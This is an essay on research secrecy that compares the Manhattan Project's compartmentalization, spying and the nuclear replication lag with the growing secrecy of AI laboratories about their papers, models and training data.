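Designing the bomb was much harder to divide up than running a factory, because nobody could predict who would need which result. The army set up Los Alamos because doing this work at scattered sites had already failed. David Hawkins wrote in the official history, excerpted in *Los Alamos Science* (1983), that the lack of an organisation in one place had seriously hampered even the early calculations.

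Groves wanted compartments inside the new laboratory as well. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 after about a month. He complained that the policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

In May, Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium at which the scientific staff discussed technical problems from across the laboratory. Groves objected that this was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves gave in for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade any discussion of other laboratories' work or of production schedules.

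When Oppenheimer set up the colloquium, he arguably got Groves to accept Los Alamos as one very large compartment, although Seidel says in *Here's your damned organization chart* that he rejected compartmentalization. The barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites remained, and Oppenheimer soon found the links with those sites inadequate. Groves tolerated free discussion among the Los Alamos scientists because they lived behind barbed wire, far from any city, and censors read their letters.

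The drawback of open discussion at Los Alamos was that each person inside could learn a great deal. The National Counterintelligence Center judged that Soviet espionage there was more useful to Moscow than at any other site, but the colloquium may not have been the cause. Los Alamos held the bomb's design, so a spy would have wanted to be there under any rules.

### Szilard against Groves

By the end of the war Szilard, who had done much to start nuclear secrecy, was one of the loudest critics of how the project practised it. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept the Americans from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The facts were available, but in different compartments. British scientists, who worked without such divisions, put them together and informed Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought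 that without compartmentalization the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944.

He put the delay at eighteen months, which seems too high. By his own dates, the British warning came roughly nine months after the Americans should have worked it out, so something else would have to account for the rest. The mistake also predates Groves, but that is little defense of him, because he later made the rules stricter.

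Szilard's other main example was thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the navy had developed. The army took it up only in 1944, after at least two scientists had broken the rules to tell Los Alamos about it. Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested information they already had. An army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. The rules cannot have been the only obstacle, because Groves had known about the navy's pilot plant since December 1942. If anything, the delay points to a different weakness in his system, in which nobody below him was in a position to see all the parts and notice what he had overlooked.

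The evidence on safety is more mixed. Y-12 handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. Harold Urey, a chemist who led part of the enrichment work, testified that the plant learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. A former member of the plant's staff told Quist decades later that the staff had known all along and had designed the equipment accordingly. The visitor suggested a larger safety margin, which the plant adopted, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

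Szilard also admitted that people ignored the rules when they got in the way. Men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not tell the army who had told him. The project's success is weak evidence that strict compartmentalization allows fast research, because some researchers did not follow it.

Groves thought his rule made the work faster. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he said he had not told even the laboratory directors everything because the project held so much of scientific interest that they would have been "frittering from one thing to another" instead of doing their own jobs. In his memoir he added that the project existed to produce a specific product, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial,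 but as only one of many critical parts of the project.

Both men had a point, but about different kinds of work. If a manager already knows how the parts of a project fit together, keeping people to their own part does little harm and may well save time. Most of the Manhattan Project's workforce built or ran plants, where this was roughly the case. In research, much of the job is finding out how the parts fit, so Szilard's objection is hard to answer. The physicist James Franck, speaking in September 1945, conceded that the army had been right to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

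Groves may have had another motive. Kenneth Nichols, his principal deputy, recalled telling the secretary of the air force in 1950 that a project of this kind needed such secrecy "to avoid interference" with its command. British scientists also found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them. A manager who controls what everyone knows is hard to overrule, so there is some reason to doubt his view of how much secrecy the work needs.

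### What made it possible

The air force secretary asked Nichols whether the government could set up a similar organisation to develop guided missiles. Nichols thought it impossible and told him, "You can only do it in time of war."

The war made people accept restrictions they would otherwise have fought. Security officers could not tell most workers what they were protecting, so they appealed to patriotism and to loyalty to the men at the front. Congress paid for the project through the army's engineering budget without knowing what it was buying. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who kept it secret from nearly all the other members. An AI project in peacetime could not count on such deference. It might get a classified budget, as the intelligence agencies do, but its existence would be public from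 the start because its supporters have been openly calling for it since 2024.

Isolated sites would be easier to arrange. Large data centres already need a lot of land and power, and a government could put a fenced laboratory next to one. The staff might be harder to persuade. Experimenters at Los Alamos had to be where the apparatus and explosives were, but an AI researcher can run experiments from any desk connected to the chips, so he would be moving to an isolated site only for security.

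The Manhattan Project had no customers for the bomb and did not need to show it to outsiders before August 1945. A state AI project would be in the same position only if it gave up commercial sales.

The government also paid for practically all work on the bomb, though private companies and universities did much of it under contract. This gave the army power over people as well as documents. When it suspected employees of the Berkeley laboratory of spying in 1943, the laboratory dismissed them, and the army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, had earlier suggested in a letter, reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, that once a bomb looked close, the government might put "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge under its control. A state AI project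 would start with several competing companies. Congress could bring them together under contracts with common security rules, but anyone who stayed outside would be free to continue their work.

When Condon resigned from Los Alamos over compartmentalization, he went back to Westinghouse, which was not building a bomb. An AI researcher who left a state project for the same reason could join a competitor, at home or abroad, and resume the same work within weeks. Groves's scientists had nowhere else to do this work. To recreate that situation, the government would have to absorb or shut down every domestic rival, and it would still have no such power over laboratories abroad.

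## What nuclear secrecy kept and what it lost

In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Groves's rules had evidently failed to keep the design from the country he most wanted to keep it from. But the design was only part of what the United States was trying to hide. A country with nuclear weapons may want to keep secret:

- that such a weapon is possible;
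- how to design one;
- how to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that the weapon needs;
- who holds fissile material, and how much of it.

Some of these secrets last much longer than others. A single explosion over a city proves to every government that the weapon is possible, but it reveals hardly anything about how to run a plutonium plant. A rival has to learn that from spies or by trial and error.

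### The withheld graphite measurement

The best-known success of nuclear secrecy came in the spring of 1940, when Szilard persuaded the Columbia group to withhold its graphite measurement. The reactors physicists were then planning needed a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The measurement showed that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, and the Americans later used it in their plutonium-producing reactors.

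German physicists measured graphite too, but they got the wrong answer. As Quist tells it, they abandoned graphite for heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never had enough of it for their key experiments. They would have noticed the mistake if they had seen the American figure. Quist thinks their programme might then have gone quite differently.

Historians dispute how much difference publishing the paper would have made. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army's weapons office knew of his doubts. According to the historian Mark Walker, officials there decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Germany was also not seriously trying to build a bomb. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that the Germans decided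 against a project on the American scale at roughly the time Roosevelt approved his, in October 1941. Withholding the paper may well have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but it probably did not prevent a German bomb, because Germany never built the factories that a bomb required.

The case for withholding Louis Turner's paper on plutonium is weaker still. Quist suggests that it could have pointed the Germans towards an easier route to a bomb. But Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in the German project, independently reached the idea that a reactor might produce a new element that would work as an explosive, and told the army so in July 1940. In a study that Hatz summarises, Katja Grace finds that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably helped bring about the stricter censorship that followed.

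Silence could also attract attention. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. His letter was not the government's first warning. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet intelligence had known of Western bomb research since September 1941.

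### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gave away

In *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, Quist calls the bombing of Hiroshima the first declassification of atomic information. He counts Nagasaki as the second, because it revealed that plutonium, like uranium, works in a bomb.

This existence proof helped other governments a good deal, because after Hiroshima nobody needed a committee to establish that a bomb was feasible. Before 1945, anyone who proposed a bomb programme was asking for a vast sum with no assurance of a result. Dennis describes how Vannevar Bush set up three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences and sought Roosevelt's approval only when the third stated that a weapon was feasible within a reasonable time.

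The government released the Smyth Report on 11 August 1945, two days after Nagasaki. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, and Groves's scientific adviser Richard Tolman had drawn up rules for what could go in. A piece of information had to pass three tests:

- It had to be important for understanding the project or truly useful to American scientists.
- Competent scientists had to know it already, or be able to work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
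- It had to have no real bearing on producing bombs, or else be something that fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last test amounts to an estimate of the replication lag for each fact. Smyth and Tolman were willing to release anything that would have stayed secret for less than a year. The method's weakness is that it treats facts one at a time. A country starting from nothing would have needed many such teams, and some would have spent their year on methods that did not work. Smyth's readers learned which ways of making fissile material had succeeded, so they could avoid much of that wasted work.

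Smyth left out how to build a bomb. Dennis notes that Smyth wrote far less about the plutonium weapon than about the uranium one, and that the chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets. A foreign government could therefore use the report to decide what to build, but its engineers still had to make each step work.

The scientists who advised on declassification did not expect the remaining secrets to be worth much for long. In November 1945 a committee under Tolman that included Oppenheimer and Lawrence told Groves that it did not believe concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. It accepted that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would leave the country disastrously weaker in perhaps twenty. Four senior reviewers went further in August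 1946. They wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information," and they thought that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country. As scientists they wanted to publish, but they also knew better than most officials how hard each result would be to rediscover.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union had sources inside Los Alamos and did not have to rely on published ones. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Klaus Fuchs handed over a sketch of the plutonium bomb with measurements and a detailed description. Theodore Hall, who had joined Los Alamos as a physicist at eighteen, separately gave the Soviets information about the same design, so they could check the two accounts against each other. David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, supplied rougher drawings.

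They were part of a much larger effort. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentions about 3,000 pages of new intelligence material. A physicist who joined the Soviet atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, most of them from classified American reports.

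In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that this saved the Soviet Union eighteen months or more. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) Dennis calls the standard source on the Soviet programme, judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which makes the saving two or three years. In September 1951 it tested a bomb of its own design, smaller and more powerful than the copy. This supports Holloway's estimate, though the designers had by then learned a lot from building the copy.

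Other historians think the spies saved less. Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the project, distrusted both his spies and his scientists, and he often used the stolen data to check results the scientists had to get themselves. Uranium was also scarce, and information about the bomb could not speed up the project while it was short of uranium. Soviet teams found more than a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. The stolen papers probably saved a year or two, but this is an informed guess.

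### How long other countries took

By the time governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four countries besides the United States had nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Carlson, 2022) lists the Soviet Union as the first to break the American monopoly, followed by Britain, France and China. The table counts from the first American tests, on 16 July 1945 for the atomic bomb and 1 November 1952 for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that an atomic bomb sets off.

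| Country | First atomic test | Years after the US | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

American officials had made very different predictions. In 1944 Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, told the secretary of war that another country could catch up in three or four years, which proved almost exactly right. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, partly because he believed it had hardly any uranium ore.

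The longer intervals are a poor measure of secrecy, because several of these countries started late. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and China in January 1955, so Britain took just under six years and China just under ten. China also received Soviet help until the two governments fell out.

American secrecy hindered Britain, an ally, more openly than any other country. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the 1946 Act cut them off from American data, much of which spies had already given to the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), concern for secrecy delayed permanent collaboration between the two countries until 1958.

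The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether a design can stay secret, because each of these countries already had atomic bombs when it tested a hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had told the Soviets about early American ideas, but those ideas did not work, and no one has shown that a spy delivered the design that did. Soviet scientists still matched the American test in only three years, and in August 1953 they had already tested a less powerful bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than three years.

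The French, however, were stuck for years even though they knew a solution existed. According to Pierre Billaud, a French weapons scientist, a British official told them in 1967 that one of their own ideas was right, and they tested it the following year. Keeping a design secret can delay a capable country for some time, but a short hint can end the delay.

Secrecy also limited public debate about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against developing the weapon, but the government did not declassify their report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that a public debate might have delayed the weapon at no risk to the country, since the Soviets recognised for themselves that it might be feasible. They are too confident that there was no risk, because Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb and nothing suggests that an American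 debate would have stopped them.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to find out how much protection secrecy about atomic bombs still gave. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the lab wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could design one from unclassified information. "Nth country" was the analysts' name for whichever state might get the bomb next.

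The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has compiled what is publicly known. The laboratory began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations.

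The three could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons expert's facial expression might have given something away. They still held high-level security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be born secret.

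They worked part-time, chose the more difficult plutonium design because it interested them more and had more room for development, and finished in about three years. Their design was too large for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima. In a 1967 State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told colleagues that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control.

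The experiment is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer protected the basic design of an atomic bomb from a government with good physicists. The three participants said they had an advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

But no one built their bomb. The laboratory judged the design on paper, and the physicists had assumed that their imaginary country owned the factories to make the parts. According to one of the report's appendices, a reactor and plutonium processing plants would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff, and plutonium was the weapon's major expense. Frank placed the physicists in the top quarter of American PhDs and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. The physicists also wrote that they saw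 no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

The Energy Department still withholds the list of published works that the three consulted, much as it tried to stop *The Progressive* from combining public facts.

### Skill that blueprints leave out

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They say that if every designer retired without training a successor, the weapon would in an important sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

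The history gives them a fair amount of support. Physicists expected the first bomb to be easy to design once they had the material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague against joining Los Alamos because the task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the bomb than the United States had taken to build the original, despite having Fuchs's description and Stalin's full backing. Britain also took longer, although it had people who had worked on the American bomb, including Fuchs until his arrest in 1950.

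Some of the other examples are less convincing. Dennis points out that Livermore, founded in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, failed in its first two tests. But its designers were trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, so the failures may show only that new designs are risky. He also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which apparently did little to help Pakistan build its own bomb sooner. If the reports are right, this is better evidence, since Pakistan had both a proven design and the material.

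The Nth Country physicists managed without tacit knowledge of bomb design because they only had to produce a design. Even so, Frank told the officials he briefed that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and think the South African programme did this to some extent.

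### Centrifuges and hidden material

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on the size of the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

Groves had considered centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down, as the National Security Archive recounts. Soviet engineers revived the idea after the war with the help of an Austrian prisoner, Gernot Zippe, who introduced a reliable bearing. The Soviet Union lost this production secret when it released Zippe in 1956. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, American intelligence agents met him on his release, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his work at the University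 of Virginia.

Kemp writes that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. He estimates that in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly every state could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programmes and found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 states out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help.

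Kemp's evidence is about centrifuges, and a country that has them may still be far from a bomb. He told MIT News that the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s, but that a state must still be able to run a research programme, which Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not do. Jenkins adds that export controls still slow countries down, because their engineers have to develop the machines and fix faults themselves.

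Centrifuges also make it easier to hide who holds fissile material, because a centrifuge plant gives inspectors and satellites much less to find. This secrecy now mostly benefits governments that want to conceal a programme. Even in the 1940s, outsiders often guessed wrong. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for that bomb. American aircraft had already picked up radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

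### Where the delay came from

The Soviet case is the best evidence of how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from the need for nuclear material. The first Soviet reactor built to make plutonium started up in June 1948, and the test followed fourteen months later, soon after there was enough plutonium for a bomb. By then the designers had had Fuchs's description for four years. The Soviet Union spent most of the time finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants, which it would have needed even with a complete set of American blueprints.

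If spying saved the Soviet Union about two years, tighter secrecy would have lengthened its delay in building a bomb from four years to about six. Secrecy would then have accounted for roughly a third of the delay, but spying removed nearly all of that third. These numbers are rough and probably understate the effect of secrecy, since some of the four years went to relearning production skills that no document contained. Even with a generous allowance for this, obtaining nuclear material was the larger cause of the delay.

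For the countries that followed, secrecy about the basic design mattered less and less. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that by 1967 three good physicists could work out a design in about three years of part-time work. France's trouble with the hydrogen bomb is the main exception. The French and Chinese atomic tests took so long mostly because of when those governments decided to start and how long they took to build the necessary industry.

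Nuclear secrecy looks more effective than it was, because fissile material was so hard to make. A rival who learned everything still had years of construction ahead. A state AI project could not count on a similar delay if a rival already had suitable chips.

Even that delay has shrunk since centrifuges became cheap. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges never built a weapon, which Kemp attributes mainly to politics. Few of them faced a serious threat, and most valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb.

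## Open publication in AI and how far it has closed

American physicists stopped publishing on fission in June 1940, more than two years before the first working reactor. AI researchers kept publishing well after their results had become valuable, so rivals, students and foreign governments could all read the same papers on the same day. The leading companies have since become much more guarded about what they publish.

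### How results became public by default

In most sciences, researchers formally publish their results in journals. In AI the main outlets are annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers take a few months to accept or reject a paper. Without waiting for that decision, many researchers post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet approved, on arXiv, a free online archive based at Cornell University. The preprint usually appears within days, and its date helps establish who had the idea first.

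No committee could hold back AI papers the way Gregory Breit's committee held back fission papers. arXiv's moderators check little more than whether a submission looks like research in the right subject, and an author they rejected could post the paper on a personal website.

Many authors also release their code so that others can rerun the experiment and build on it. They compare methods on public benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring. One benchmark, ImageNet, tests whether a program can name what a photograph shows. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15 per cent of the photographs wrong with five guesses at each, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. The result showed the whole field that this accuracy was possible, and anyone who wanted to repeat it could read the paper.

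Researchers build their reputations on papers that others cite, so companies that wanted to hire them had to let them publish. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures the technology news site Sifted took from the start-up Zeta Alpha. Only Google and Meta had more influence. Albergotti reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026) that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, remembers when only a few dozen people worked on AI properly and most of them were good friends.

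### One idea, from Google to its rivals

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google posted a preprint called *Attention Is All You Need*. They had designed the transformer, a type of neural network, and tested it mainly on translation. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together.

It turns each token into three rows of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. To work out how much one token should draw on the others, the network multiplies its query by every token's key, which gives a score for each, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It then averages the values, weighted by those shares. The whole operation fits on one line:

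Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. Chips can do these multiplications in parallel, which made it practical to train on far more text. The Google team trained its best translation model in three and a half days on eight chips and released the code.

A year later OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, built its first GPT model on the transformer, which the T stands for. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made OpenAI a serious threat to Google's business. Google holds patents on parts of the technique, but they have earned the company nothing, according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

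Google also gained from publishing its transformer research. It used transformers in its own products and could read for free what others learned about them. Secrecy might not have lasted long either, because a group in Montreal had already published the basic idea of attention in 2014 as an addition to older networks. Even so, people at the company seem to regret the decision. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," in a report that Slashdot reposted as *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

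### How the companies closed up

OpenAI's first restrictions covered weights rather than methods. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, but described the model in a paper. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and listed the training data.

That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report described the model as "Transformer-style" and said it was trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then refined using people's ratings of its answers. It left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, without saying which mattered more.

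Outsiders had to guess at the model's design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates that an ordinary network of the assumed size would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper therefore suggests that the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Google had also published a model of this kind, so outsiders could find a plausible answer in the open literature, but they could not check it.

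OpenAI reported GPT-4's benchmark results, safety tests and known weaknesses at length. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI with setting a reporting style that later GPT releases and other companies followed. Readers of such reports learn a good deal about how a model behaves but very little about how to make one.

DeepMind also restricted its research papers. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff said it was most reluctant to release findings that rivals could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. The sources were anonymous, but Hassabis largely confirmed the trend in January 2026. He told Albergotti that commercial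 pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

DeepMind's six-month embargo resembles the Smyth Report's third test for release, which allowed publication of facts that a small college team could rediscover within a year. DeepMind's managers apparently think six months is long enough to profit from many ideas. Competitors can run their own comparisons of the models, so the managers have less reason to hide unflattering ones from them, and part of this secrecy probably protects Google's image more than its lead.

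Younger companies often publish little. 许 describes a study by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford, of all 317 private AI companies that had been worth over a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for almost 40 per cent of the group's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where such companies now announce most of their work, so it overstates how little they disclose and is better evidence that they have stopped writing for peer review.

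Meta has changed course more than once. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It later released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Muse Spark, which replaced Llama on 8 April 2026, was completely closed. Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

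Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, in August. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). On 12 October Meta announced its most capable models yet and offered them through its own paid service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released an open model far bigger than Glimmer (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta seems willing to release a model openly once it has a better one to sell.

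Companies also keep whole models to themselves for a time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind the major chatbots are used internally for months before release. Companies spend some of that time on safety testing, but they also have little reason to sell competitors a tool that speeds up AI research. According to an Axios report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most capable models at all. If companies withhold models because of those doubts, rivals might not even learn that such models are possible, as they now do from product launches.

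### What developers still disclose

The table compares OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, which is one of the more detailed reports from a Chinese developer.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Transformer-style" only | Full description | Visible in the released model |
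| Number of weights | Withheld | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 816 billion, of which 42 billion work on each token |
| Amount of training text | Withheld | 14.8 trillion tokens | Absent |
| Content of the data | Public and licensed material | General description | Absent |
| Computing used | Withheld | 2.8 million chip-hours | Absent |
| Training method | Broad outline | Detailed description | Mention of extra safety training |

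A developer that releases a model's weights cannot hide the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it, but it can still hide how it made the model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of weights used for each token times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's figures give 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't give the number of tokens, so nobody can make the same estimate from it.

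Other Chinese developers make a similar choice. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds that most of the country's leading AI companies publish weights but withhold their training data, data-cleaning methods and training code. Developers in both countries now guard their data more closely than anything else. One reason may be legal rather than competitive, since a list of sources would help copyright holders sue.

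The closed American developers disclose less about design. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI scored zero for basic model information, such as size and architecture. The open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 overall, so publishing weights did not make either company transparent in other respects. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), finds that companies disclose more about tests of capabilities and risks than about data or computing.

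The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but this exaggerates the change because the researchers replaced some questions and made others stricter. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies they approached agreed to report on themselves, and in 2025 only 30 per cent did. Transparency had not improved by the following spring. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that another Stanford publication, the 2026 AI Index, found that the most advanced models were the least transparent.

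### Commercial secrets and state secrets

Nearly all of this secrecy is commercial. The company decides what to hide and can change its mind, as Meta did. US law protects information as a trade secret if the owner takes steps to keep it secret and it has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that this can include weights, algorithms, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability may qualify.

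The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a trade secret's owner against theft and broken promises of secrecy, but a rival may use whatever it discovers independently or learns by taking apart a product it lawfully obtained.

Suppose two companies independently discover that feeding a model its training data in a certain order halves the cost of training. Both may use the trick, and neither can sue the other. If one publishes it, the other loses its secret too. If Congress extended the born-secret doctrine to AI, neither company could publish its own discovery.

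Governments have begun to restrict AI without going that far. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were to approve customers one by one. Officials were concerned that people might use the model in cyberattacks. The reported order controlled access to a finished product, not research papers.

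China has gone further towards controlling the knowledge itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the weights of leading models and the private know-how behind them, including source code, architecture and training techniques. According to ChinaTalk, the rules would cover any model that meets one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold for training operations, but four had passed the one for weights.

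The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open weights or published papers. The American government took nearly the opposite position in the *Progressive* case, claiming that even published facts could become secret in combination. ChinaTalk considers the exemption flawed because it gives companies a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rules take effect.

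### When the public has a right to know

Lawmakers who worry about dangerous AI want companies to publish more about their safety work. This can conflict with trade secrecy, because a company's method for testing its models may be valuable. Hattingh gives the example of a new and very efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic premise. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law.

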